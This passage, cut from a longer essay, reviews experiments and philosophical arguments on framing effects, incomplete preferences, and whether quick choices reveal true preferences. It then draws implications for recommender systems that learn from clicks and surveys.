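When students kept conflicting answers, they said 57% of the time that the two situations were different enough to justify it, and 25% of the time that they found some options equally good. When they revised their answers, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake at first, but 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret these changes as students coming to understand their own preferences better. The procedure could also have created a new preference,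 in which case the reconsidered choice is weaker evidence of what the person wanted all along.

### Judging the rule before the gamble

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked about the axioms first. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a simple rule drawn with coloured circles. They could have the rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves, with real money at stake. The experiment also included control axioms that prescribed the opposite, such as picking C over A after choosing A over B and B over C.

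Participants adopted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms only about 10% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the axioms they had adopted than those they had not. They broke adopted axioms in 30% of cases and the others in 24%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers then showed participants each clash between a rule they had adopted and a choice they had made. In 47% of clashes with the real axioms, participants changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13% and left the clash unresolved in 37%. With the control axioms, they changed their choices in only 20% of clashes and dropped the rule in 35%. Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards.

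Herweg and colleagues suspected that this design favoured the axioms, so they changed it in an experiment at the University of Bonn. They left out the control axioms, because an absurd rule can make an ordinary one look better. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of decision rules. They also let participants revisit all their choices, not just the conflicting ones.

Finally, they picked gambles that people might have a reason to choose even though doing so would violate an axiom. In one example, a random number from 1 to 100 determined the payout. Both gambles gave a 20% chance of €30, but the first gave a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so choosing the second violates the dominance axiom. However, for 20 of the numbers, the first gamble paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing out on €30 might knowingly choose the second.

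With these changes, adoption of the axioms averaged 61%, ranging from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. The main analysis covered 948 cases, one for each of 237 people on each of four axioms. About 59% of the cases involved no violation and 16% were hard to interpret. Of the remaining 25%, Herweg and colleagues classified about 70% as intentional violations and 30% as mistakes.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. People were more likely to revise their choices for a real axiom than for its control when the axiom was transitivity or independence of irrelevant alternatives, but there was no reliable difference for the other four axioms. They then tested independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online and confirmed the effect, though it was smaller.

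### Why the results disagree

| Study | Participants | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch (1989) | 31 students | Compare two versions of a problem | 10% thought the disease versions called for different treatment |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) | 292 students | Answer both versions 50 minutes apart | 72% gave the same answer to the disease problem |
| McKenzie and colleagues (2025) | Not reported | Judge different answers, then read arguments | People who showed the effect found it mildly reasonable |
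| Slovic and Tversky (1974) | 29 people | Read arguments about the independence axiom | Few revised |
| Benjamin and colleagues (2020) | 596 students, 237 of them twice | Revise conflicting choices | Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) | 110 in the laboratory | Adopt rules, choose, then resolve clashes | 47% of clashes ended with choices that fitted the rule |
| Herweg and colleagues (2026) | 237 in the main analysis | Similar, without control axioms | About 70% of clear violations were intentional |
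| Bayle and colleagues (2026) | Earlier data and 451 new participants | Separate analysis of each axiom | Revision effect for two axioms out of six |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from demand effects, in which participants change their behaviour because they guess what the researcher hopes to see. Pointing out a conflict on screen implies that it needs fixing. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording did this by telling students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another option in the other. The options also had the same letters in each format, which made the supposedly right answer easy to spot.

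The placebo cases only partly answer this worry. They show that students did not change their answers just because a computer asked. But a placebo screen displayed two answers that already matched, so a student who wanted to please the researchers had nothing to correct. For a better test, Benjamin and colleagues suggest that future experiments ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back.

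Breig and Feldman had people make 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of those choices, without mentioning any conflict or axiom. An index of agreement with expected utility theory, where 1 is perfect agreement, still rose from 0.676 to 0.761. Choices therefore became somewhat more consistent without pressure from the experimenter, but the rise closed only about a quarter of the gap to perfect agreement. Experiments that explain an axiom cannot remove this pressure entirely, because a clearer explanation also makes it more obvious what a good participant would do.

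Arguments can also lead people away from the axioms. Slovic and Tversky gave participants a case for breaking the axiom, while Nielsen and Rehbeck gave theirs a neat rule and no reason to reject it. Benjamin and colleagues think this difference may explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck found so much more support for the axioms.

Control axioms address a different concern, that people accept any rule a researcher offers. Their low adoption rate in the laboratory rules this out. But the controls were less successful in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up with 500 people, which used only the independence axiom and its opposite. People who had adopted a rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the real axiom or its opposite. At least in that sample, changing a choice to fit a rule was weak evidence that the rule is a good one.

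The same follow-up included a test of reflective thinking, made up of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. When their choices conflicted with the independence axiom, people with below-average scores changed their choices to fit it 36% of the time and gave up the axiom 17% of the time. For people with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. The higher scorers sided with the axiom less often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if careful thought led people to accept it.

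Bayle and colleagues attribute much of the variation to complexity. People can easily see the conflict in picking soup when pie is on the menu and salad when it isn't, but a conflict between mixtures of gambles is harder to see. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data, people changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with independence of irrelevant alternatives, 34% with independence and 29% with dominance. Dominance was also the axiom they had adopted most often, so failing to notice the conflict explains the low figure better than deliberately rejecting the axiom does.

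Complexity does not explain everything, though. Consistency is the simplest axiom, and people changed their choices in 79% of clashes with it, yet Bayle and colleagues found no reliable effect there either. This is probably because the laboratory data contain only seven clashes with the control version of consistency, too few for a useful comparison. Complexity is also a poor explanation in the disease problem, where people need only one subtraction to see that the two descriptions are equivalent.

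The results also depend on how researchers score the answers. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake only if the person changed the choice and ended up endorsing the axiom. They counted it as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it. Someone who had declined the axiom at the start and then clicked through the revision stage without thinking would therefore be counted as violating it intentionally, so the figure of 70% may include a good deal of inertia. Nielsen and Rehbeck's scoring had the opposite weakness, because they offered revisions only to people who had already adopted the rule.

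The experiments on axioms support a modest version of the premise. People correct many conflicts that are easy to see, and they keep others for reasons they can state. There is less evidence on redescription itself, and it is more divided. The data don't justify a designer in assuming either that every user would reject the influence of the wording or that users are happy with it.

### Which answer do people keep?

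People who want to answer both versions the same way must still decide which answer to keep. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students tended to keep whichever answer they had given first, so their final answer could depend on which version they saw first.

Benjamin and colleagues found no format whose unaided choices predicted where people ended up after reconsidering, though they had expected people to move towards their answers in the simpler formats. They did find some sign that students were settling on stable answers. The students' unaided choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their reconsidered choices matched 72.2%. The rise is small, but it would be unlikely if students had only been resolving inconsistencies in their answers at random.

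Another approach is to put both descriptions into one problem. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky in 1988, and James Druckman in 2001, described outcomes to one group as lives saved, to a second as lives lost and to a third as both. In each study, the share of the third group that chose the gamble fell between the shares in the other two. Druckman regarded the combined version as a measure of preferences unaffected by any one frame. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky thought it might help people by drawing attention to both sides of the outcome, but that when a person's decision changes with the wording, choices alone can't establish what that person really prefers.

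## Is it irrational to respond to a description?

Responding to a description can be irrational, since framing sometimes leads people to take an option that is worse by their own standards. But a change of wording can also give a listener useful information, or tip a choice on which the person had no firm preference. In those cases, responding to the wording is not clearly a mistake, though that alone doesn't show that an automated system should copy the resulting choice.

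### The case for invariance

A person who chooses a treatment or an investment has to live with the outcome, however it was described. If two descriptions give the same outcomes the same probabilities, switching from one to the other gives her no reason to change her mind. Tversky and Kahneman observed that theorists usually assume this without stating it as an axiom. A theory that treats a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities makes this assumption implicitly, because the list doesn't include the wording.

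Responding to a description also has a practical drawback, because it gives whoever picks the words control over the choice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another 128 people imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups faced the same choice, between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500, but 72% of the first group took the certain amount, compared with only 36% of the second. An adviser who earns a commission on gambles would therefore have a reason to use the second version.

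In principle, such a person could pay to end up where she started. Suppose she holds the gamble and pays $1 to swap it for the certain $400 when the adviser describes both as gains. The adviser then describes both as losses, and she pays another $1 to swap back. She now has the same gamble and $2 less.

Few people would fall for that twice in a row, but the paired gambles from the 1981 paper show a similar loss in a single sitting. Most people seem to have taken each decision separately. A sure gain of $240 appealed to 84% of them more than a 25% chance of $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Prospect theory predicts both choices. With the made-up value function used earlier for the disease problem, the sure gain is worth √240 ≈ 15.5 and the risky gain ¼ × √1,000 ≈ 7.9. The sure loss is worth −2√750 ≈ −54.8 and the risky loss ¾ × (−2√1,000) ≈ −47.4.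 The problem appears only after adding the two decisions together:

| Combination | Share choosing it | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | 73% | $240 + $0 = $240 | $240 − $1,000 = −$760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | 3% | $1,000 − $750 = $250 | $0 − $750 = −$750 |

No attitude to risk can justify the popular combination for someone who prefers more money to less.

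Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment with real rather than hypothetical stakes, and 28% of participants still chose a dominated combination. When they showed the combined gambles instead, nobody in the laboratory chose a dominated one. They also proved that anyone who evaluates decisions separately will choose a dominated combination in some simple pair of decisions, unless their willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are.

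Redescribing a single decision can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman presented two lotteries in which the prize depended on the colour of a marble. When the description listed five colours, one lottery clearly paid at least as much as the other for every colour, and all 88 respondents chose it. For another 124 people, they merged colours that paid the same amount, so that the better lottery had one winning colour and two losing ones, while the worse had two winning and one losing. In this version, 58% chose the worse lottery, even though one in ten respondents would play their chosen lottery for real.

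McKenzie and colleagues argue that most framing effects are not errors, but they accept that choosing a dominated combination can be one. They doubt that this happens much outside the laboratory, because experimenters calibrated the amounts very precisely to produce it and because people in familiar situations tend to stay consistent with their earlier choices.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

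An 85% survival rate and a 15% mortality rate are logically equivalent, because if one figure is true the other must be. But people normally hear these figures from a speaker, who does not choose between them at random. A listener can reasonably infer something from the choice, and this inferred information is called information leakage. If a doctor who thinks well of a treatment tends to mention the survival rate, a patient who hears that rate has learned something about the doctor's opinion.

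The simplest demonstration comes from experiments, reviewed by McKenzie and colleagues, in which people described a four-ounce measuring cup holding two ounces of water. They were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had previously been full than if it had previously been empty. People who read that someone had called a glass "half empty" tended to conclude that it had been full before. "Half empty" was a stronger clue than "half full" because speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, so they need more of a reason to use the less common phrase.

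Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie used real cups of water to rule out the possibility that participants were just guessing what the researchers wanted. Each participant started with one full cup and one empty cup, and poured water from the full cup into the empty one until both were half full. The experimenter then asked them to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started full.

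The same reasoning applies to opinions. In a 1989 experiment, participants acting as supervisors set the budget for a research team. They gave more money to a team described as having 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one described as having 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50, although the two records are identical. Sher and McKenzie instead told participants that a team was either very impressive or very unimpressive and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention the successes if they had been told the team was impressive. So a manager who gives more money to the team with "30 successes" may be correctly inferring that the colleague who described it thinks well of it.

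None of this proves that the inferences cause the framing effect, but Leong and colleagues tested that in 2017 using a basketball player described as having either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. One group rated the player and, as usual, rated him more highly when they read "made". A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how well a typical player shoots, and those who read "made" gave lower estimates. A third group saw both figures for the player, along with one estimate from the second group. These people rated him more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made". They had never seen a one-sided description, so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect.

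Participants who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical player does. They were as susceptible as everyone else on a question about a medical treatment, so they were no better at resisting frames in general.

This is strong evidence that a good deal of attribute framing comes from sensible listening, but it limits the invariance principle more than it refutes it. A defender can reply that two descriptions are equivalent only if they give the listener the same relevant information, and that people should still ignore differences that tell them nothing. Mandel (2022) makes a related point for researchers in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, arguing that if the descriptions in an experiment are not equivalent, the results don't show whether people are rational.

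The leakage account fits the disease problem less well. For leakage to explain a framing effect, speakers must have a reason for their choice of wording, and that reason must justify the listener's choice. With a single treatment or player, a positive description suggests a good one, so the listener rates it more highly. In the disease problem, the speaker describes both programmes in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. Even if "saved" signals optimism, the optimism applies equally to the certain programme and the gamble, so it is hard to see why it should favour the certain one. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how the speaker's reason for the wording would justify that preference.

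### Choosing without a complete ranking

Invariance also depends on the assumption that people have what economists call complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, a person prefers the first, prefers the second, or values them exactly equally. If so, one option will generally be best, and someone who picks different options under different descriptions must be wrong at least once.

If someone is exactly indifferent between two job offers, a pay rise of one dollar in either should decide the matter. Most people who struggle to choose between jobs would still struggle after the rise. They neither prefer one offer nor value the two exactly equally, so their preferences are incomplete.

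McKenzie and colleagues give an example with two attributes. Suppose the options are flats, each with one score for location and one for size. The buyer thinks that a point of location is worth somewhere between two and three points of size, but has no more exact view. One flat scores (5, 5), with location first. The table compares it with several alternatives, using both ends of the buyer's range (the last two rows extend the original example):

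| Flat | Total if location counts double | Total if location counts triple | Compared with (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 15.0 | 20.0 | – |
| (4, 6) | 14.0 | 18.0 | Worse |
| (4, 7.5) | 15.5 | 19.5 | Unranked |
| (4, 7.7) | 15.7 | 19.7 | Unranked |
| (4, 8.1) | 16.1 | 20.1 | Better |

The (4, 7.5) flat comes out ahead at one end of the range and behind at the other, so the buyer's values don't determine which flat is better. Adding 0.2 points of size doesn't change this, because the flat still doesn't come out ahead at both ends. If an advertisement that stresses location leads the buyer to one flat and an advertisement that stresses size would have led to the other, neither choice is a mistake, because neither advertisement hides a better choice from the buyer.

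Assuming that preferences are complete is convenient in mathematics, but it is not a convincing requirement for people. It would require everyone to have an exact price for a hat, down to a fraction of a cent, above which they would rather keep the money. McKenzie and colleagues see no evidence that people have such prices and no reason why they should.

The objection only excuses choices between unranked options. It doesn't excuse choosing the (4, 6) flat over the (5, 5) one, or choosing the worse marble lottery. It also gives the buyer no reason to follow the advertisement, since tossing a coin would be just as good. And a series of choices that are each harmless can still leave the buyer worse off. The buyer might swap (4, 7.5) for (5, 5), and later swap (5, 5) for (4, 7.4). Neither swap goes against the buyer's values, but the final flat has the same location as the first and less space.

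People can avoid this by remembering an arbitrary choice and sticking to it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the tendency to carry an early choice forward may serve this purpose. If so, the Princeton students who repeated their first answer to the disease problem 50 minutes later were not necessarily being lazy.

### Descriptions that bring out different reasons

Some people care a great deal about two options and still cannot rank them, unlike a buyer with vague values, who may not care much which flat she gets. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that people who care deeply but cannot rank their options can be right to value one outcome differently under two descriptions, even when they know it is the same outcome. He replied to 27 commentaries on this argument in *Frames and rationality* (2022).

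His best-known example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play. A goddess has becalmed his fleet, and he can free it only by sacrificing his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They would be cyclical if the two descriptions of the killing counted as one option, but he thinks people choose between outcomes as they describe them.

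Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to have different preferences under different descriptions, because good preferences rest on reasons and a single description of a hard problem makes some of those reasons difficult to see. Someone who wants to consider the problem properly should look at it under several descriptions, and may find that each supports a different preference.

He applies the idea to self-control. A person who would rather have another drink now than a clear head tomorrow might still prefer "having resisted temptation" to the drink. Both descriptions refer to the same outcome, but the second gives her a reason to refuse the drink.

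Bermúdez does not extend this defence to the classic experiments. He thinks participants in them typically fail to notice that the options are the same, and back down once someone points it out. But McKenzie and colleagues' experiments on reasonableness suggest that many do not. In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) argues that rational framing effects may be more common than Bermúdez assumes and may occur even in many standard experiments. In the disease problem, for instance, one person might want to guarantee that somebody survives, while another wants to keep open the chance that everybody does. Both aims are respectable, and each wording could make one of them easier to see.

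Other commentators thought Bermúdez had misdescribed his examples. Lau's *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* compares Agamemnon with someone who prefers coffee to tea but chooses tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. The preference for coffee holds only when all else is equal, so the choice does not conflict with it. Similarly, Agamemnon can prefer in general not to murder his daughter and still have one overall preference about this particular killing, however he describes it. Lau treats the drinker who faces temptation the same way. If resisting temptation has a value of its own, that value was always part of the outcome, and she had forgotten to count it.

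Lau's reply works well for the drinker but is less convincing when a person has taken everything into account and still has no overall preference. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, discuss such a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student was torn between looking after his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He ranks staying first as a son and leaving first as a citizen. If he has no further principle for weighing the two duties, his preferences are incomplete, and different descriptions may direct his attention to one duty or the other. Sher and McKenzie think incompleteness gives Bermúdez's conclusion a firmer basis than quasi-cyclical preferences do.

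They also admit that, although they think the student should consider both duties, they have not explained how he should combine them. The standard theories of choice do not help, because they start from preferences that are already complete. Bermúdez's defence also applies only to people who can move between descriptions and compare the reasons each one reveals. A student in the disease experiment who saw only the "die" version had no chance to do this.

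### Schelling's tax problem

An example from the economist Thomas Schelling, which Tversky and Kahneman retell, is harder to explain as a conflict between two values. Many tax systems charge families with children less than childless families on the same income. A government can write this into law either by setting a standard rate for childless families and giving parents an exemption, or by setting a standard rate for families with two children and charging childless families a premium.

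Schelling asked his students whether the child exemption should be larger for the rich than for the poor, and they said no. But when he described the same system as charging childless families a premium, they wanted the childless rich to pay a larger premium than the childless poor. The exemption and the premium are the same sum, the difference between what families with and without children pay. If that difference is $1,000 for poor families, the students' first answer means that it should be no more than $1,000 for rich families, and their second means that it should be more, so no tax table can satisfy both.

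The students seem to have favoured the poor both times when in doubt. A larger exemption for the rich sounds like a gift to them, and an equal premium sounds harsh on the poor. This rule gives opposite answers because its result depends on which family is described as normal.

Kahneman drew a radical conclusion from this in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011): in the tax, disease and lung cancer problems, "there is no underlying preference that is masked or distorted by the frame" (quoted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians). In his view, people have preferences only about the problems as described.

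If he is right, a record of what people chose under one description is a poor guide to what they would want under another. It is also pointless to correct the record for the influence of the wording in the hope of finding the true preference, because there may not be one. The error in Ludwig and colleagues' formula then has no single value for anyone who still has no ranking of the options after considering them fully.

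Suppose that, in the original disease problem, 22% of the students would favour the certain programme under any description, 28% would favour the gamble, and the other 50% have no preference between the two and go along with the wording. Then 72% (22 + 50) would choose the certain programme in the "saved" version and 22% in the "die" version, exactly as in the 1981 results. On this account, no student made a mistake in either version. The earlier estimate that at least one version was wrong by 25 points or more assumed that every student had a definite preference. Yet a system that learned from the "saved" answers would still wrongly attribute a taste for certainty to the half of the students who have no preference.

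Kahneman's conclusion is probably too strong as a general rule. Half the students in this example have a preference, and the Cornell students' choices became slightly more stable when they reconsidered them, which suggests that some were finding out what they wanted. Even people who cannot rank the two programmes would presumably rather save 300 people for certain than 200. Most people's preferences are better described as incomplete than absent, so an adviser can still use them.

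### When a program picks the words

The information-leakage defence depends on who chose the wording. In an experiment, participants are randomly assigned a description, so its wording carries no information about the treatment or the team. The same is true when a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users. Participants and users usually don't know this, so they draw the same inferences that serve them well in conversation.

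Some invented numbers show how badly this can go. Suppose that half of all research teams are strong, and that colleagues mention successes when describing 80% of strong teams and 40% of weak ones. Someone who hears about successes should then put the chance that the team is strong at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%. The table shows what happens if the listener keeps making this inference while something else picks the words:

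| Who or what picks the words | Strong teams described by successes | Weak teams described by successes | Listener's estimate that the team is strong | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knowledgeable colleague | 80% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| A random draw | 50% | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| A designer who always mentions successes | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| A program that flatters weak teams most | 40% | 80% | 67% | 33% |

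The last row is the worrying one. When a program adjusts its wording to win as many acceptances as possible, nothing restricts its praise to good options. If flattering words increase acceptances most for weak options, the program will learn to use them there, and listeners who sensibly treat praise as a sign of quality will be misled. Default settings carry the same risk. McKenzie and colleagues note that people can read a default as a recommendation, which is reasonable only if whoever set it had the user's interests in mind.

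When a user's preferences are incomplete and leave two options unranked, no single answer is correct, and whoever picks the frame in effect picks the answer. A designer can still rule out options that are worse by the user's own standards, such as the dominated combination of gambles. Among the remaining options, predicting what the user will choose under the current wording partly means predicting the designer's own influence. An optimising program can also present choices to the same user many times and in many ways. This makes it much easier to hit on the calibrated sequences that McKenzie and colleagues consider rare in ordinary life, and a user who forgets earlier choices could end up with the smaller flat.

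When values conflict, a designer has a reason to show more than one description, because Bermúdez's argument applies only to people who can compare them. A program that shows each user only the most persuasive frame prevents that comparison. Looking for a single neutral description doesn't solve the problem. Kahneman and Tversky considered putting every problem into a standard form, and asked whether the form for a public health programme should use total deaths, deaths from all diseases, or deaths from the disease in question. Each is accurate, but each makes the same 200 survivors look like a different share of the problem.

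## Why use quick, unaided choices as a guide?

If no description is neutral, a designer who sets aside people's quick choices has to replace them with something else, which could be worse. Most defenders of unaided choices accept that framing effects are real but doubt that anyone else, or even the chooser when thinking more carefully, would reliably do better.

### What outsiders don't know

In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman (2009) compare advisers who want to correct people's choices with the central planners Friedrich Hayek criticised. Hayek argued that no planner could collect the scattered knowledge that buyers and sellers use every day. Rizzo and Whitman think advisers face the same problem with a person's tastes, temptations and circumstances. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, so an adviser can't simply ask for it.

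Their evidence comes from Joel Waldfogel, who in 2005 compared how much people valued their own purchases and the gifts they received. People got between 10% and 18% more value per dollar from their own purchases. Partners, and possibly grandparents, were the only givers who chose about as well as the recipients did. If friends and siblings choose badly for someone they know, a distant policymaker will probably do worse. But the purchases were mostly things like jumpers, books and CDs, and people soon learn whether they like those, so the result doesn't tell us much about pensions or surgery. A recommender system may also have thousands of records of a user's own choices, which friends and siblings don't have.

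A more serious difficulty is that we can't tell from an inconsistency which choice was the mistake. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't make either price the right one.

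Rizzo and Whitman find the same problem with patience. Suppose someone prefers $100 in two years to $85 in one year, but a year later takes the $85 immediately instead of waiting for the $100. She values a dollar that arrives a year later at 90 cents when both dates are in the future, but at 80 cents when she could have the money now. The $100 is therefore worth $90 to her at first, which is more than $85, but only $80 a year later. An adviser could make her consistent by applying either rate, or any rate in between, to all her decisions. An adviser who chose the 90-cent rate because patience is admirable would be replacing her values with their own.

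People's biases also differ in direction. Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, cite a study in which 29% of people gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, while 37% gave too much weight to the future. Applying the same correction to everyone would therefore make many people's bias worse. Two biases can also offset each other in the same person. Someone who is too reluctant to make an effort now but overestimates what it will achieve may work about the right amount, and correcting only the overestimate could then lead them to work too little.

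In *Hayekian behavioral economics* (2021), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a partial answer. He proposes looking at what people choose under favourable conditions, such as when they are well informed, so that the adviser uses the choosers' knowledge instead of guessing at it. Rizzo and Whitman reply that much of Sunstein's case rests on what policymakers could do if they had the relevant knowledge, and that the difficulty is getting it.

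It can also be hard to agree on which conditions are favourable. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, the economist Robert Sugden discusses an experiment in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payout and the other the rate of return. Some participants didn't understand compound interest, and the experimenters treated their valuations of the stated payout as the correct ones. Sugden objects that investment firms routinely use both figures and that neither is more correct than the other. The experimenters seem to have the better case, because a saver who can't convert a rate into a sum of money needs the payout figure to know what she will have to spend. But in most framing problems, neither description is easier to understand than the other, as with "200 saved" and "400 die".

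### Respecting a choice and copying it

Sugden would give up the search for true preferences. He argues that people have good reason to want opportunities, whatever they later do with them. A 30-year-old choosing a pension plan can know that a larger pension is better for her before she knows whether she will spend it on a cruise, on care or on a home for stray dogs. A financial adviser can tell her so without judging what matters in her life. On this view, people's choices don't have to be consistent to deserve respect.

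This is a good argument for leaving people free to choose, but a weaker one for training a system to predict their choices, because a recommender system acts before the user does. When it puts ten videos at the top of a feed and thousands far below, it affects which ones the user notices. A system that perfectly reproduced last month's clicks could still give users a narrower range of options than they would like.

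Some people also want fewer opportunities. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015) criticises Sugden for assuming that people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject any kind of self-constraint. Rizzo and Whitman share Sugden's distrust of paternalism, but they give the example of a worker who is paid in cash and often drinks away his wages on the way home. He starts taking a route that avoids the bar, or asks his employer to pay him through the bank. They conclude that an observer should consider all of his choices together, since the new route reveals something that the drinking alone does not. By the same reasoning, to respect its users' choices, a video site should count the time limits they set and the channels they mute as well as what they watch.

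### Plentiful behaviour, scarce answers

Recommender systems could ask users what they want instead of relying on clicks, but very few users answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question with about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of these questions. That gives fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few readers completed a news recommender's weekly surveys, although the team running it had tried to keep them short.

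Platforms can train a model to predict missing survey answers, but the predictions may be poor. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for only 4% (0.2²) of the variation in the answers.

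Surveys also have frames. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses people who leave almost at once. Survey answers also require little sacrifice, while watching a video takes at least some time. Rizzo and Whitman point out that someone can say "I want to save more" without giving up any money, perhaps to seem prudent to others or to herself.

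But having a lot of data doesn't correct a bias. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, while surveys usually go to a random sample. A few thousand answers from a random sample can give a better estimate of what users think than a billion clicks from the most active users, if the people who respond resemble those who don't. Kuaishou has an enormous amount of behavioural data, but Li and colleagues call it a noisy and biased stand-in for satisfaction.

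Survey answers are scarce, which is a good reason to use behaviour as an input, but it doesn't follow that behaviour should be the target. A system can use clicks and viewing time to predict what a user would say in a survey, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items.

### When intuition is skilled

Some quick judgements are better than anything the person could work out on paper. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units have detected life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. Experienced fire commanders usually consider only one plan, imagine carrying it out and act on it if it seems to work.

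Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had studied intuitive mistakes. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) presents a shared account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory. This can work only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice and good feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) describes a consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

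Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's performance, the price would already reflect it, so long practice doesn't help. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them, and their illness seemed to confirm his hunches.

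Everyday choices differ a great deal by these standards, even within one field:

| Choice | Are there reliable cues? | Does the chooser get good feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Another episode of a familiar series | Yes | Yes, about enjoyment |
| An evening of short videos | Some | Quickly about each video, slowly or never about the evening |
| A painkiller for a recurring headache | Yes | Usually within hours |
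| Surgery or radiation for cancer | Yes, but mainly to specialists | Too late, and only about the chosen treatment |
| The weekly groceries | Yes | Yes |
| How much to save for retirement | Some | Decades later |

Quick choices are most trustworthy when they are frequent and small, as are many of the choices that recommender systems handle. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, describe how a person who has had good experiences with a publisher's dictionaries may feel good about another one without remembering the earlier purchases. But they also note that people often work out what they care about while choosing, in which case there may be no stored experience for the quick choice to reflect.

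Confidence doesn't distinguish good intuitions from bad ones. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from skill or from a crude shortcut. Even experts are skilled at only part of their work. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. This may be why the experienced physicians in the lung cancer study were as susceptible to the wording as their patients. Years of practice can teach doctors to recognise a tumour without teaching them how they would feel about the same odds if they were worded differently.

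### Can people think too much?

Reflection is a risky standard if careful thought sometimes makes choices worse. The best-known evidence is *Thinking Too Much* (1991), in which Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams. Experts at a consumer magazine had ranked 45 jams, and these five ranged from 1st to 44th. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam.

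The experts' ranking is a questionable standard, since there is nothing wrong with preferring a jam that experts dislike. In 1993, Wilson and his colleagues used a better standard, which was how satisfied people were later with their own choice. They let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous picture. Students who had analysed their reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students. Wilson argues that people name reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to fit. It is easier to explain why a joke is funny than why a painting is pleasant to live with.

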